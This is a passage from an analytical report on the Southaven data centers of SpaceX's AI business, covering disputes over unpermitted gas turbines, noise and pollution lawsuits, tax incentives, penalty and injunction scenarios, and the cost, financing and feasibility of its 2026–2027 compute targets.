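The oldest turbines don't fit that explanation, because they arrived in August 2025 and their 12 months ended in August 2026. Unless SpaceXAI has replaced them, MDEQ is letting them stay longer than its original advice allowed, which makes it harder to call them temporary.

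ServerNews also mentions a 2025 permit for 15 turbines that lasts until 2027. This is almost certainly the Colossus 1 permit, which health officials in Memphis issued after a similar dispute over unpermitted turbines. xAI lost some of its turbines in that dispute, but the data center stayed open.

### Noise and air pollution

The power plant is about half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice. Gaffney visited Colonial Hills, a nearby neighborhood, and described the sound as a constant drone, like a plane that takes off but never leaves. A $7 million sound wall did little to muffle it. Taylor Logsdon lives there, and her children say the noise keeps them up at night.

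Residents have sued over the noise in federal court. They call it a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a whole community, and want to represent others affected by generators at three data centers. According to Law360's *Residents Ask To Drop SpaceX From Data Center Noise Suit*, they agreed in August to drop SpaceX as a defendant, which would leave two other Musk companies in the case. If the residents win, the court could award damages or impose restrictions such as quieter equipment and limited hours. Limited hours would be the greater problem for the companies because the chips run day and night.

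Mississippi Today reported on 15 October that SpaceXAI has offered to buy homes near its Southaven data centers. Buying out the closest neighbors could reduce the number of people with a strong noise claim. It would do much less to end the NAACP's case, because air pollution travels farther than noise. For some families, the value of an offer would depend on what other homes they could afford. Logsdon's house cost $79,000 and the mortgage is about $500 a month, and she doubts that her family could pay for a move.

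Most of the published pollution figures are calculations of what the plant could emit in a year, and the plaintiffs' lawyers are the ones who published them:

| Pollutant | The first 27 turbines | The enlarged plant |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides, which help form smog | More than 1,700 tons | More than 5,000 tons |
| Fine particles | Up to 180 tons | More than 400 tons |
| Formaldehyde, which can cause cancer | 19 tons | More than 47 tons |

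The calculated increase is plausible, because nitrogen oxide emissions would roughly triple and the plant's capacity grew to between 2.4 and 3.6 times the original 495 MW. Such calculations usually assume that every turbine runs at full power all year, so actual emissions are probably lower.

Fewer measurements are available. A University of Tennessee study linked earlier turbine use to more air pollution in Greater Memphis, according to the news aggregator Particle News. In the same summary, an MDEQ official said the permanent plant would not expose nearby residents to unhealthy levels of pollution. Both statements could be true, because the permanent turbines have a permit that limits their pollution and the earlier ones ran without one.

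The pollutants are linked to asthma, heart disease and cancer, and it is reasonable to worry about a plant this close to homes. But no study seems to have measured its effect on the health of people in Southaven. The NAACP doesn't need such a study to win its lawsuit, because its main claim is that the company ran the turbines without a permit.

### What Mississippi and Southaven get

State leaders defend the project on economic grounds. When xAI announced Macrohardrr in January 2026, the Mississippi Governor's Office described the investment of more than $20 billion as the largest economic development project in the state's history. The office promised hundreds of permanent jobs in DeSoto County and tax revenue for schools, police, firefighters and parks. The land swap for Gun Range brought Southaven another $40 million for city facilities.

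The state is also giving up revenue by exempting xAI from sales and use tax on computing equipment and software, under a program for data centers. At Mississippi's general sales tax rate of 7%, that saves the company $700 million for every $10 billion it spends on them. Southaven and DeSoto County agreed to "fee-in-lieu" arrangements, which let xAI pay a negotiated fee instead of its normal property tax. The governor's announcement doesn't give the size of the fees, so it's unclear how much of the promised revenue the city and county will receive.

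The number of jobs is also uncertain. Harress reported 100 for the whole Southaven development, while the governor announced "hundreds". Data centers need many workers during construction but few afterward. If 100 is right, the $20 billion planned for Macrohardrr alone comes to $200 million per permanent job, so the fees may matter more to Southaven than the jobs.

These benefits give officials a reason to settle disputes rather than halt construction. If SpaceXAI stopped work, the city could lose fees and the governor's flagship project would fail.

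### Why fines are unlikely to stop the work

Macrohardrr's $20 billion for 220,000 chips comes to about $91,000 per chip, including the building and other equipment. At that rate, Gun Range and Spam would cost about $38 billion, and one rack of 72 chips would cost about $6.5 million, more than the entire $6.1 million stormwater penalty.

Waiting for permits would cost far more than the possible penalties. Gun Range would need about 500 MW for its computing equipment. Cleanview estimates income of $10–12 million a year per megawatt, so the site could earn roughly $14–16 million a day. The table compares the penalties with that income.

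| Penalty | Amount | Equivalent in Gun Range revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Stormwater, one site | $25,000 a day | 2–3 minutes |
| Stormwater, all three sites | $6.1 million in total | 9–11 hours |
| Clean Air Act, one violation | $124,426 a day | 11–13 minutes |
| Clean Air Act, 27 turbines as separate violations | $3.4 million a day | 5–6 hours |

Only the last row could add up to a serious sum. If all 27 turbines ran without permits from the end of 2025 until 6 December 2026, the maximum penalty would be about $1.1 billion. Courts often impose much less than the maximum, and SpaceXAI's reliance on MDEQ's advice is a good argument for leniency. Even the full amount would be about 7% of the $15.8 billion that SpaceX spent on AI equipment and facilities in the second quarter of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026).

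From a purely financial point of view, SpaceXAI does better by building first and paying later.

### What an injunction or a permit limit could do

An injunction would differ from a penalty because SpaceXAI couldn't keep the turbines running by paying. Its effect would depend on how many turbines it covered. The complaint names 27, but the NAACP's count of illegal turbines has since reached 57, according to ServerNews.

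If the court shut down only the original 27 turbines, the campus would lose about 0.5 GW. If the new TVA connection is as large as Musk said, the remaining supply could run the older buildings at their November level plus one to three blocks of 110,000 chips. Gun Range or Spam could still open, but probably not both in full.

Shutting down all 69 temporary turbines would leave SpaceXAI with mainly the grid connection and any finished part of the permanent plant. The grid connection alone would supply about 450 MW less than the older buildings need at full load. To start the new sites, SpaceXAI would then have to turn off chips elsewhere, perhaps including chips it rents to customers.

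When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a judge normally considers how likely the plaintiffs are to win, whether they would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and how an order would affect the defendant and the public. The October ruling helps the NAACP show that it is likely to win, while the Pentagon's declaration helps xAI's argument about the effects of an order. The TVA connection could weaken that argument, because a company with another source of power has a weaker claim that losing its turbines would be disastrous.

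Brown could also choose a milder remedy, such as a deadline for pollution controls or a cap on how many turbines run at once. An order to shut everything down overnight seems unlikely, and xAI would almost certainly appeal it. If the injunction request, filed in May, is still undecided in July 2027, the temporary turbines should be gone anyway, and the suit would then be mostly about penalties.

After that date, the permanent plant's permit matters more. It allows 41 turbines, so SpaceXAI would need approval to add more. If a state court canceled the permit, the campus could lose its permanent gas-fired power just as the temporary supply ends. A judge could instead send the permit back to MDEQ for corrections and let the plant run in the meantime, in which case SpaceXAI would lose little computing time.

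## What the two sites contribute to the 2027 target

If Gun Range and Spam open on schedule, they will count toward the 2.5–3 GW of computing capacity that Musk expects by the end of 2026, not the 10 GW that SpaceX plans to add in 2027. The two sites would supply roughly a third of the 2026 capacity and about 7% of the 13 GW he expects by the end of 2027.

### The different versions of the target

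Reports about the plan often confuse additions with totals, and computing with the power and cooling that SpaceX builds for it.

On SpaceX's first earnings call, on 4 August, Musk said the company would end 2026 with over 2 GW of computing (SpaceX, 2026). For the end of 2027, he suggested a total "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5". When an analyst asked about permits, chips and turbines, Musk gave a separate target of 20 GW for power and cooling. He expected to reach only about 15 GW of that, because perhaps a quarter of the projects would run late.

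He raised the targets on the next call, on 20 October, according to the translation in 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Over 2 GW at the end of 2026 | Total computing |
| 4 August | Closer to 10 GW than 5 GW at the end of 2027 | Total computing |
| 4 August | 20 GW targeted, about 15 GW expected, at the end of 2027 | Total power and cooling |
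| 7 August | 6–8 GW in 2027, possibly well over 10 GW | Computing added, as SemiAnalysis reported it |
| 20 October | 2.5–3 GW at the end of 2026 | Total computing |
| 20 October | 10 GW in 2027 | Computing added |
| 20 October | At least 13 GW at the end of 2027 | Total computing |
| 20 October | 20 GW in 2027 | Power and cooling added |
| 20 October | Over 20 GW in 2027, a small possibility | Total computing |

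The 13 GW figure is the 10 GW addition plus about 3 GW already in place. If SpaceX ends 2026 with only 2.5 GW, adding 10 GW will leave it slightly short.

The 6–8 GW figure comes from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who wrote after the August call that Musk "conservatively" aimed to add that much in 2027. SpaceX's transcript contains no such statement. The number may come from subtraction, since going from 2 GW to a total of 8–10 GW means adding 6–8 GW.

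Other reports changed the meaning of the targets. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) gave the August figure as "up to 10 gigawatts", which makes it a maximum. In November, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that SpaceX had raised its estimate to about 13 GW "in 2027". Readers could easily mistake that figure for the amount added that year.

SpaceX calls its own measure nameplate compute. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the company multiplies the number of GPUs installed at the end of a quarter by their power draw, leaving out cooling and electrical losses. A GPU therefore counts once it is installed, even if it isn't yet in use.

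SpaceX's numbers are higher than Epoch AI's. On the October call, chief financial officer Bret Johnsen expected nearly 2.2 GW by the end of that month, or nearly 2 GW in one of the transcripts that Cape Fear Advisors compared. Epoch's estimates for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in late November add up to about 1.6 GW of IT power, which is 0.4–0.6 GW less. Minihard would use about 0.5 GW when full, and SpaceX may be counting chips there that Epoch doesn't yet consider operational.

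Losses account for part of the gap between the computing targets and the higher power and cooling targets. At the 10–15% allowance SemiAnalysis uses, 13 GW of computing needs 14.3–15 GW of facility power. The 15 GW that Musk expected in August would barely cover it. He wants a surplus because GPUs cost much more than the equipment around them, so idle power capacity is cheaper than idle GPUs.

### How the sites fit into the 2026 total

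With every planned chip installed, Colossus 1 and the three older buildings at Colossus 2 would have about 2.1 GW of IT power. Gun Range and Spam would bring the total to about 3 GW.

These figures closely match Musk's two forecasts for the end of 2026. In August he expected over 2 GW, and in October, after Southaven had approved the design of Gun Range, roughly 3 GW. The two sites are probably the main reason the forecast went up. If SpaceX's nameplate figures are closer to server power, the totals would be 1.8 GW without the new sites and 2.7 GW with them. Even then, SpaceX would need most of the chips planned for Gun Range and Spam to reach the bottom of Musk's October range.

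A delay would also move capacity from the 2026 count to the 2027 count. If SpaceXAI fills the older buildings by New Year but installs the chips at the new sites in February and March, SpaceX would start 2027 with about 2.1 GW, and the late chips would count toward that year's additions. It could then add 10 GW that year and still finish with only about 12 GW. The 13 GW total is therefore a better test of the plan than the 10 GW addition.

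### How much faster SpaceX would have to build

Adding the two sites' 840 MW in about four months works out to 2.5 GW a year, a quarter of the pace that the 2027 target requires. SpaceX's reported capacity has grown more slowly than that:

| Period | Capacity added | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.4 GW | 1.6 GW |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Gun Range and Spam, over four months | 0.84 GW | 2.5 GW |
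| Fourth quarter of 2026, by Musk's forecast | 0.8–1.3 GW | 3.2–5.2 GW |
| 2027 target | 10 GW | 10 GW |

The comparison with the two sites is slightly unfair to SpaceX because it is also filling Minihard and building elsewhere. The fourth-quarter forecast covers the whole company, and if SpaceX met it and kept up the same pace throughout 2027, it would finish the year with about 6–8 GW. The top of that range would meet Musk's August target but fall 5 GW short of the October one.

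Musk also expected to bring about 200,000 GB300s online in each remaining month of 2026 and to continue at that rate in 2027, mostly with Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. That would be 2.4 million chips a year. If each used 2 kW, as a GB300 does, they would add only 4.8 GW.

Rubin chips probably need more power each. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* gives an estimate for the August target, which called for adding roughly 8 GW. Dividing 8 GW by two million chips gives 4 kW each, or less if there are more chips. At 4 kW each, 2.4 million chips would add 9.6 GW, which is close to the target.

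Musk's two statements can both be roughly right, but construction would still have to speed up, because SpaceXAI would be installing the same number of chips each month while providing up to twice as much power and cooling. On the October call, Musk said power, cooling and infrastructure were tighter constraints than chips.

### Where the other 10 GW would come from

On 3 November, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 GW under construction at old and new SpaceX sites. If that figure includes Gun Range and Spam, at most about 2.7 GW of it is for 2027, and less if it also includes Minihard. The rest of the 10 GW target would have to come from projects that hadn't started two months before 2027 began.

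| Site | Size | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | Probably over 1 GW | Apparently under construction |
| Colossus 3, Cochise County, Arizona | 6 GW | Proposed, county vote due on 9 December |
| Grimes County, Texas | Unknown | Possible data center beside a planned chip factory |

Starbase is the campus in South Texas where SpaceX builds and launches its Starship rockets. SemiAnalysis reports that by 14 September it had identified more than 2 GW of new sites there and at Colossus 2. If Gun Range and Spam make up about 0.9 GW of that, Starbase accounts for the remaining 1.1 GW or more. SpaceX is converting parts of a site it already controls, so it doesn't have to search for land or make a deal like the one in Southaven.

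Colossus 3 would be by far the largest addition. Its planned 6 GW is more than twice what all of Colossus 2 would use for computing when full. If that includes cooling and losses, about 5.2–5.5 GW would be left for computing.

Even if the county votes in favor, SpaceX is unlikely to finish most of Colossus 3 by the end of 2027. It would have to build the equivalent of about 13 Minihards in a little over a year, and the first Minihard took at least six months to go from steel frame to working chips. Crews can work on many buildings at once, but each one needs power, cooling, network equipment and specialists to start it up. Even finishing a first section of 1 or 2 GW by then would be exceptional.

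The possible site in Grimes County is for Terafab, a chip factory planned by Musk that would cover 100 million square feet and use over 10 GW. SpaceX representatives have talked to county officials about the factory. Knuhtsen and colleagues think it will likely also have a data center, which SpaceX would rent to other companies. Terafab's chips can't help with the 2027 target, because SpaceX aims to begin volume production in the third quarter of 2028, according to 东方财富网's *算力狂飙、星舰高飞！SpaceX财报会* (2026).

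SpaceX also plans to put computers in orbit, launching the first of its Starmind satellites in 2027. Each is built around a 72-chip Vera Rubin computer. At up to 4 kW per chip, a satellite would provide less than 0.3 MW, so a gigawatt would take at least 3,500 of them. Starship would have to launch them alongside SpaceX's new communications satellites, and Musk expects only one or two flights a week for most of the year. So nearly all of the 10 GW would have to be on the ground.

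The satellite project could still affect the ground sites. Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX would use the same simplified rack design in its data centers, because it should cost less than Nvidia's normal rack. A simpler rack could also be quicker to install. But SpaceXAI has built quickly partly because it repeats a design it knows, and the first racks of a new design may have new faults.

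#### A training cluster twice the size of Gun Range

Musk plans to have a cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin chips running by the end of June 2027 and calls it the most powerful training cluster in the world. It would have twice as many chips as Gun Range, and each chip should be faster. At 2–4 kW per chip, it would add about 0.9–1.8 GW.

He announced the cluster without naming a location. Starbase seems the most likely of the three sites above, since work there has apparently begun. SpaceXAI could instead expand Colossus 2 again. In either case, Gun Range would be SpaceX's newest large training site for only a few months. Its GB300s would still be useful for smaller training runs, experiments, or customers.

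### What Gun Range and Spam cost

Epoch AI reportedly puts the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion for 946 MW of IT power, or $37.8 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the 958 MW at Gun Range and Spam would cost about $36 billion, close to the $38 billion implied by the budget for Macrohardrr.

Other estimates vary by a factor of more than two:

| Basis | Cost per GW | Gun Range and Spam | 10 GW in 2027 |
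|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Fear Advisors, low | $22.5 billion | $19–22 billion | $225 billion |
| Cape Fear Advisors, high | $34.5 billion | $29–33 billion | $345 billion |
| Epoch AI, reported | $37.8 billion | $36 billion | $378 billion |
| SemiAnalysis | $50 billion | $42–48 billion | $500 billion |

The ranges for the two sites cover both 840 MW of server power and 958 MW of IT power.

Cape Fear Advisors calculated its low figure from SpaceX's spending plan for the fourth quarter, dividing the smallest amount of money by the largest amount of new capacity. For the high figure, it divided everything SpaceX had spent on AI equipment and facilities through September, $58.8 billion, by the 1.7 GW then installed. That spending includes unfinished buildings, so the result should be too high. But SpaceX's capital spending leaves out equipment it gets through leases and other financing, which came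 to $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. This may partly explain why Epoch's estimate is even higher.

SemiAnalysis uses $50 billion as a round number for capacity that SpaceX will build in 2027, probably with newer and more expensive chips. That figure is less suitable for the GB300s at Gun Range and Spam.

SpaceX's spending suggests that the end-of-year push is real. In August, Johnsen told analysts to expect capital spending in each of the next two quarters to be about the same as the second quarter's $18.4 billion. Third-quarter spending was close to that, at $19.6 billion, but in October SpaceX forecast $35–40 billion for the fourth. That is about $17–22 billion more than Johnsen's guidance implied, or roughly half the cost of the two sites. Some of the increase may be for Starbase or for chips that SpaceX will install in 2027.

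### How SpaceX would pay for 2027

Ten gigawatts would cost $225 billion at the lowest estimate, or about $56 billion a quarter over a year. SpaceX earns far less. Its net income for the third quarter was $4.4 billion, compared with a loss of $1.1 billion a year earlier (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*).

A more generous measure is adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, taxes, the declining value of equipment and some other costs. It was $8.8 billion in the third quarter, about 60% of revenue. SpaceX expects revenue of $33–37 billion in the first quarter of 2027, so at the same margin it would have $20–22 billion to put toward construction. If it spread the work evenly over the year and paid for it as it went, it would still be about $35 billion short in that quarter. The gap would shrink later if SpaceX quickly found paying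 customers for each new site.

SpaceX raised $85.7 billion by selling shares to the public and another $25 billion by selling bonds, part of which repaid a $20 billion short-term loan. On 30 June it held $100 billion in cash and securities. But capital spending in the second half of 2026 should come to $55–60 billion, and the business will cover only part of that.

The bonds carry average interest of 5.855%, so every $100 billion borrowed at that rate would cost about $5.9 billion a year. SpaceX could afford this if the new data centers earn what it expects. Lenders might ask for a higher rate, because AI chips lose much of their value before the bonds' average term of 11.7 years ends.

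#### The chip order

Most of the money would go to Nvidia. In August, Musk said SpaceX would build exclusively with Nvidia chips and receive "a very significant percent" of the GPUs Nvidia makes in 2027. SemiAnalysis had told its clients on 23 June that suppliers were discussing an additional order of 5–10 GW for 2027.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect Nvidia to help finance the purchase, for example by letting SpaceX pay for the chips over time. They suspect this is why SpaceX decided against competing chips from Google and AMD. Such an arrangement would make the plan much easier to fund, but neither Nvidia nor SpaceX seems to have confirmed one.

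The size of the order alone is a problem. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX's purchases in 2027 would equal 29–58% of Nvidia's current annual revenue, while Nvidia's largest direct customer accounts for 16%. The actual share would be smaller because Nvidia's sales are growing, but Nvidia would still have to sell SpaceX a large part of its added output while other big customers are asking for more. Nvidia would also take on substantial risk if it lent SpaceX the money to buy the chips.

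Memory could limit the order too. Musk estimated in August that memory production was growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200%. In October he put more emphasis on power and cooling, but a shortage of memory chips would hold back Nvidia and all its customers.

### What the chips could earn in rent

SpaceX hopes to recover the money by renting out computing power. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1. Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bavto (2026).

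Google's price works out to about $8,400 a month per GPU, or $11.50 an hour. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use $3 an hour as a conservative price for GB300s in one of their models. They attribute most of the difference to a premium for fast delivery.

As an illustration, here is what the two new sites would bring in at each price if SpaceX rented out every chip all year:

| Scenario | Rent per year | Time to earn back $36 billion |
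|---|---|---|
| All 420,000 chips at Google's price | $42 billion | 10 months |
| Only Spam's 200,000 chips at Google's price | $20 billion | 22 months |
| All 420,000 chips at $3 an hour | $11 billion | 3 years and 3 months |

The first row fits Johnsen's statement that new computing equipment pays for itself in less than a year. But Bavto questions what that claim includes, and the calculation leaves out electricity, staff, repairs, interest and taxes. It also assumes that SpaceX rents out Gun Range, which Musk intends for training. If SpaceXAI uses Gun Range for Grok, the second row is more realistic, and the rest would have to come from Grok revenue.

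SpaceX has given different figures for how much capacity it will keep. In August, Musk guessed that training Grok might take about 10% of capacity. In October, the company described a flexible split, with half for its own products and half for customers, according to 东方财富网's summary of the call. The two figures are compatible if SpaceX uses much of its half to run Grok for paying users.

At 2 kW per chip, Google's price comes to about $50 billion a year for each gigawatt. SemiAnalysis simulated how much text a leading AI model could produce on GB300s and estimated that Anthropic or OpenAI could sell it for over $100 billion. On those figures, an AI company could pay SpaceX's rent and still have half the revenue left. This assumes its customers buy all that text at today's prices. If AI companies add computing faster than demand grows, they will have to charge less and won't be willing to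 pay SpaceX as much.

#### Why short contracts worry lenders

Google's contract would bring in about $30 billion if it ran until June 2029, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that the Google and Anthropic agreements allow cancellation with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can therefore count on only three months of rent from Google, or $2.8 billion. That is less than a third of the roughly $9.5 billion that 110,000 GB300s and their share of the buildings cost at Epoch's rate.

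A lender would normally want a customer to commit for long enough to repay the loan. Here SpaceX carries nearly all the risk. Customers are most likely to leave when computing becomes cheaper elsewhere, and SpaceX would then have to rent the same chips to someone else for less. If this happened at several sites at once, its income could fall sharply while its debt stayed the same.

SpaceX prefers short contracts. If computing remains scarce, it can raise the price every few months, and customers may accept a very high price more readily when they know they can leave. In the summer it signed six-month contracts worth $6.7 billion, starting in October. SpaceX's backlog of signed business, which also includes rockets and satellite services, grew from $47.5 billion at the end of June to $63 billion in the third quarter.

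Those other businesses make SpaceX a safer borrower than a company that only rents out chips. Its Starlink satellite internet and other communications services made an operating profit of about $2.4 billion in the third quarter. That could pay the interest on a lot of debt but would cover only a small fraction of the construction costs for 2027.

Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha, a financial research service, told Axios in August that many investors also feared AI infrastructure wouldn't earn enough to justify the cash it needs. SpaceX's October results eased some of that concern, and the shares rose more than 8% in late trading. The AI business had made an operating profit of $431 million, after a loss of $1.26 billion in the previous quarter.

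### Is 13 GW feasible?

SemiAnalysis thinks the 2027 target is possible. By early November the firm had identified more than 9 GW of data center capacity for SpaceX, and it expects that builders can find more land with access to gas and easy permits. Minihard was SpaceXAI's first data center on an empty plot, and the company should be able to build the next ones faster. SpaceX casts its own turbine blades, which could shorten its wait for power equipment. It is also trying to buy hundreds of homes near Colossus 2, partly to house construction workers.

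SemiAnalysis also has a fairly good record on this question. In September 2025, before the first cluster was running, it called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data center, and the campus very likely passed 1 GW in June 2026. In August 2026, the firm judged that SpaceX was on track for Musk's target at the time, a total of about 10 GW.

Identifying 9 GW of sites is much easier than building them, and even 9 GW would leave SpaceX 4 GW short of 13 GW. SpaceX also doesn't have enough power yet for all of those sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues compare 13 GW with all the data center capacity Google has built since 1999. They use the comparison to show SpaceX's ambition, but it is also a good reason for doubt, since Google has far more experience with data centers and has had far more time.

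SpaceX would also lose some of the advantages it had around Memphis. There it could convert empty warehouses, run turbines in Mississippi without permits for up to a year, and move the same crews between neighboring buildings. In Arizona it would need new crews and new agreements with local officials. Opponents in other states could also cite the October court ruling on the Southaven turbines as a precedent, though it doesn't bind courts there.

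The new management is harder to judge. In September, The Information reported that the rocket engineers now in charge might slow the expansion, but Musk cites the same team as his main reason for confidence. In August he compared the team's move into data centers to the New York Yankees playing a children's baseball team.

Both could be right at different times. Engineers who stop to redesign a building or rack lose time at first but may gain it back when they repeat the design at ten sites. SpaceX added less capacity in the third quarter than in the second, which fits a temporary slowdown. This is weak evidence, though, because chips tend to arrive in batches large enough to change a quarter's total. The fourth quarter will be more informative, since SpaceX has to add at least 0.8 GW to meet the low end of its forecast.

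A delay would matter more in 2027 because SpaceX would be building so much at once. At an even pace, 10 GW a year is about 0.83 GW a month, almost the combined capacity of Gun Range and Spam. Musk's earlier dates for Colossus 2 mostly slipped by two to five months. If SpaceX found all the sites, power, chips and money it needs but ran equally late, it would end 2027 with roughly 9–11 GW. It would have less if most of the capacity were due in the second half of the year, which seems likely because Colossus 3 is still waiting for its first vote.
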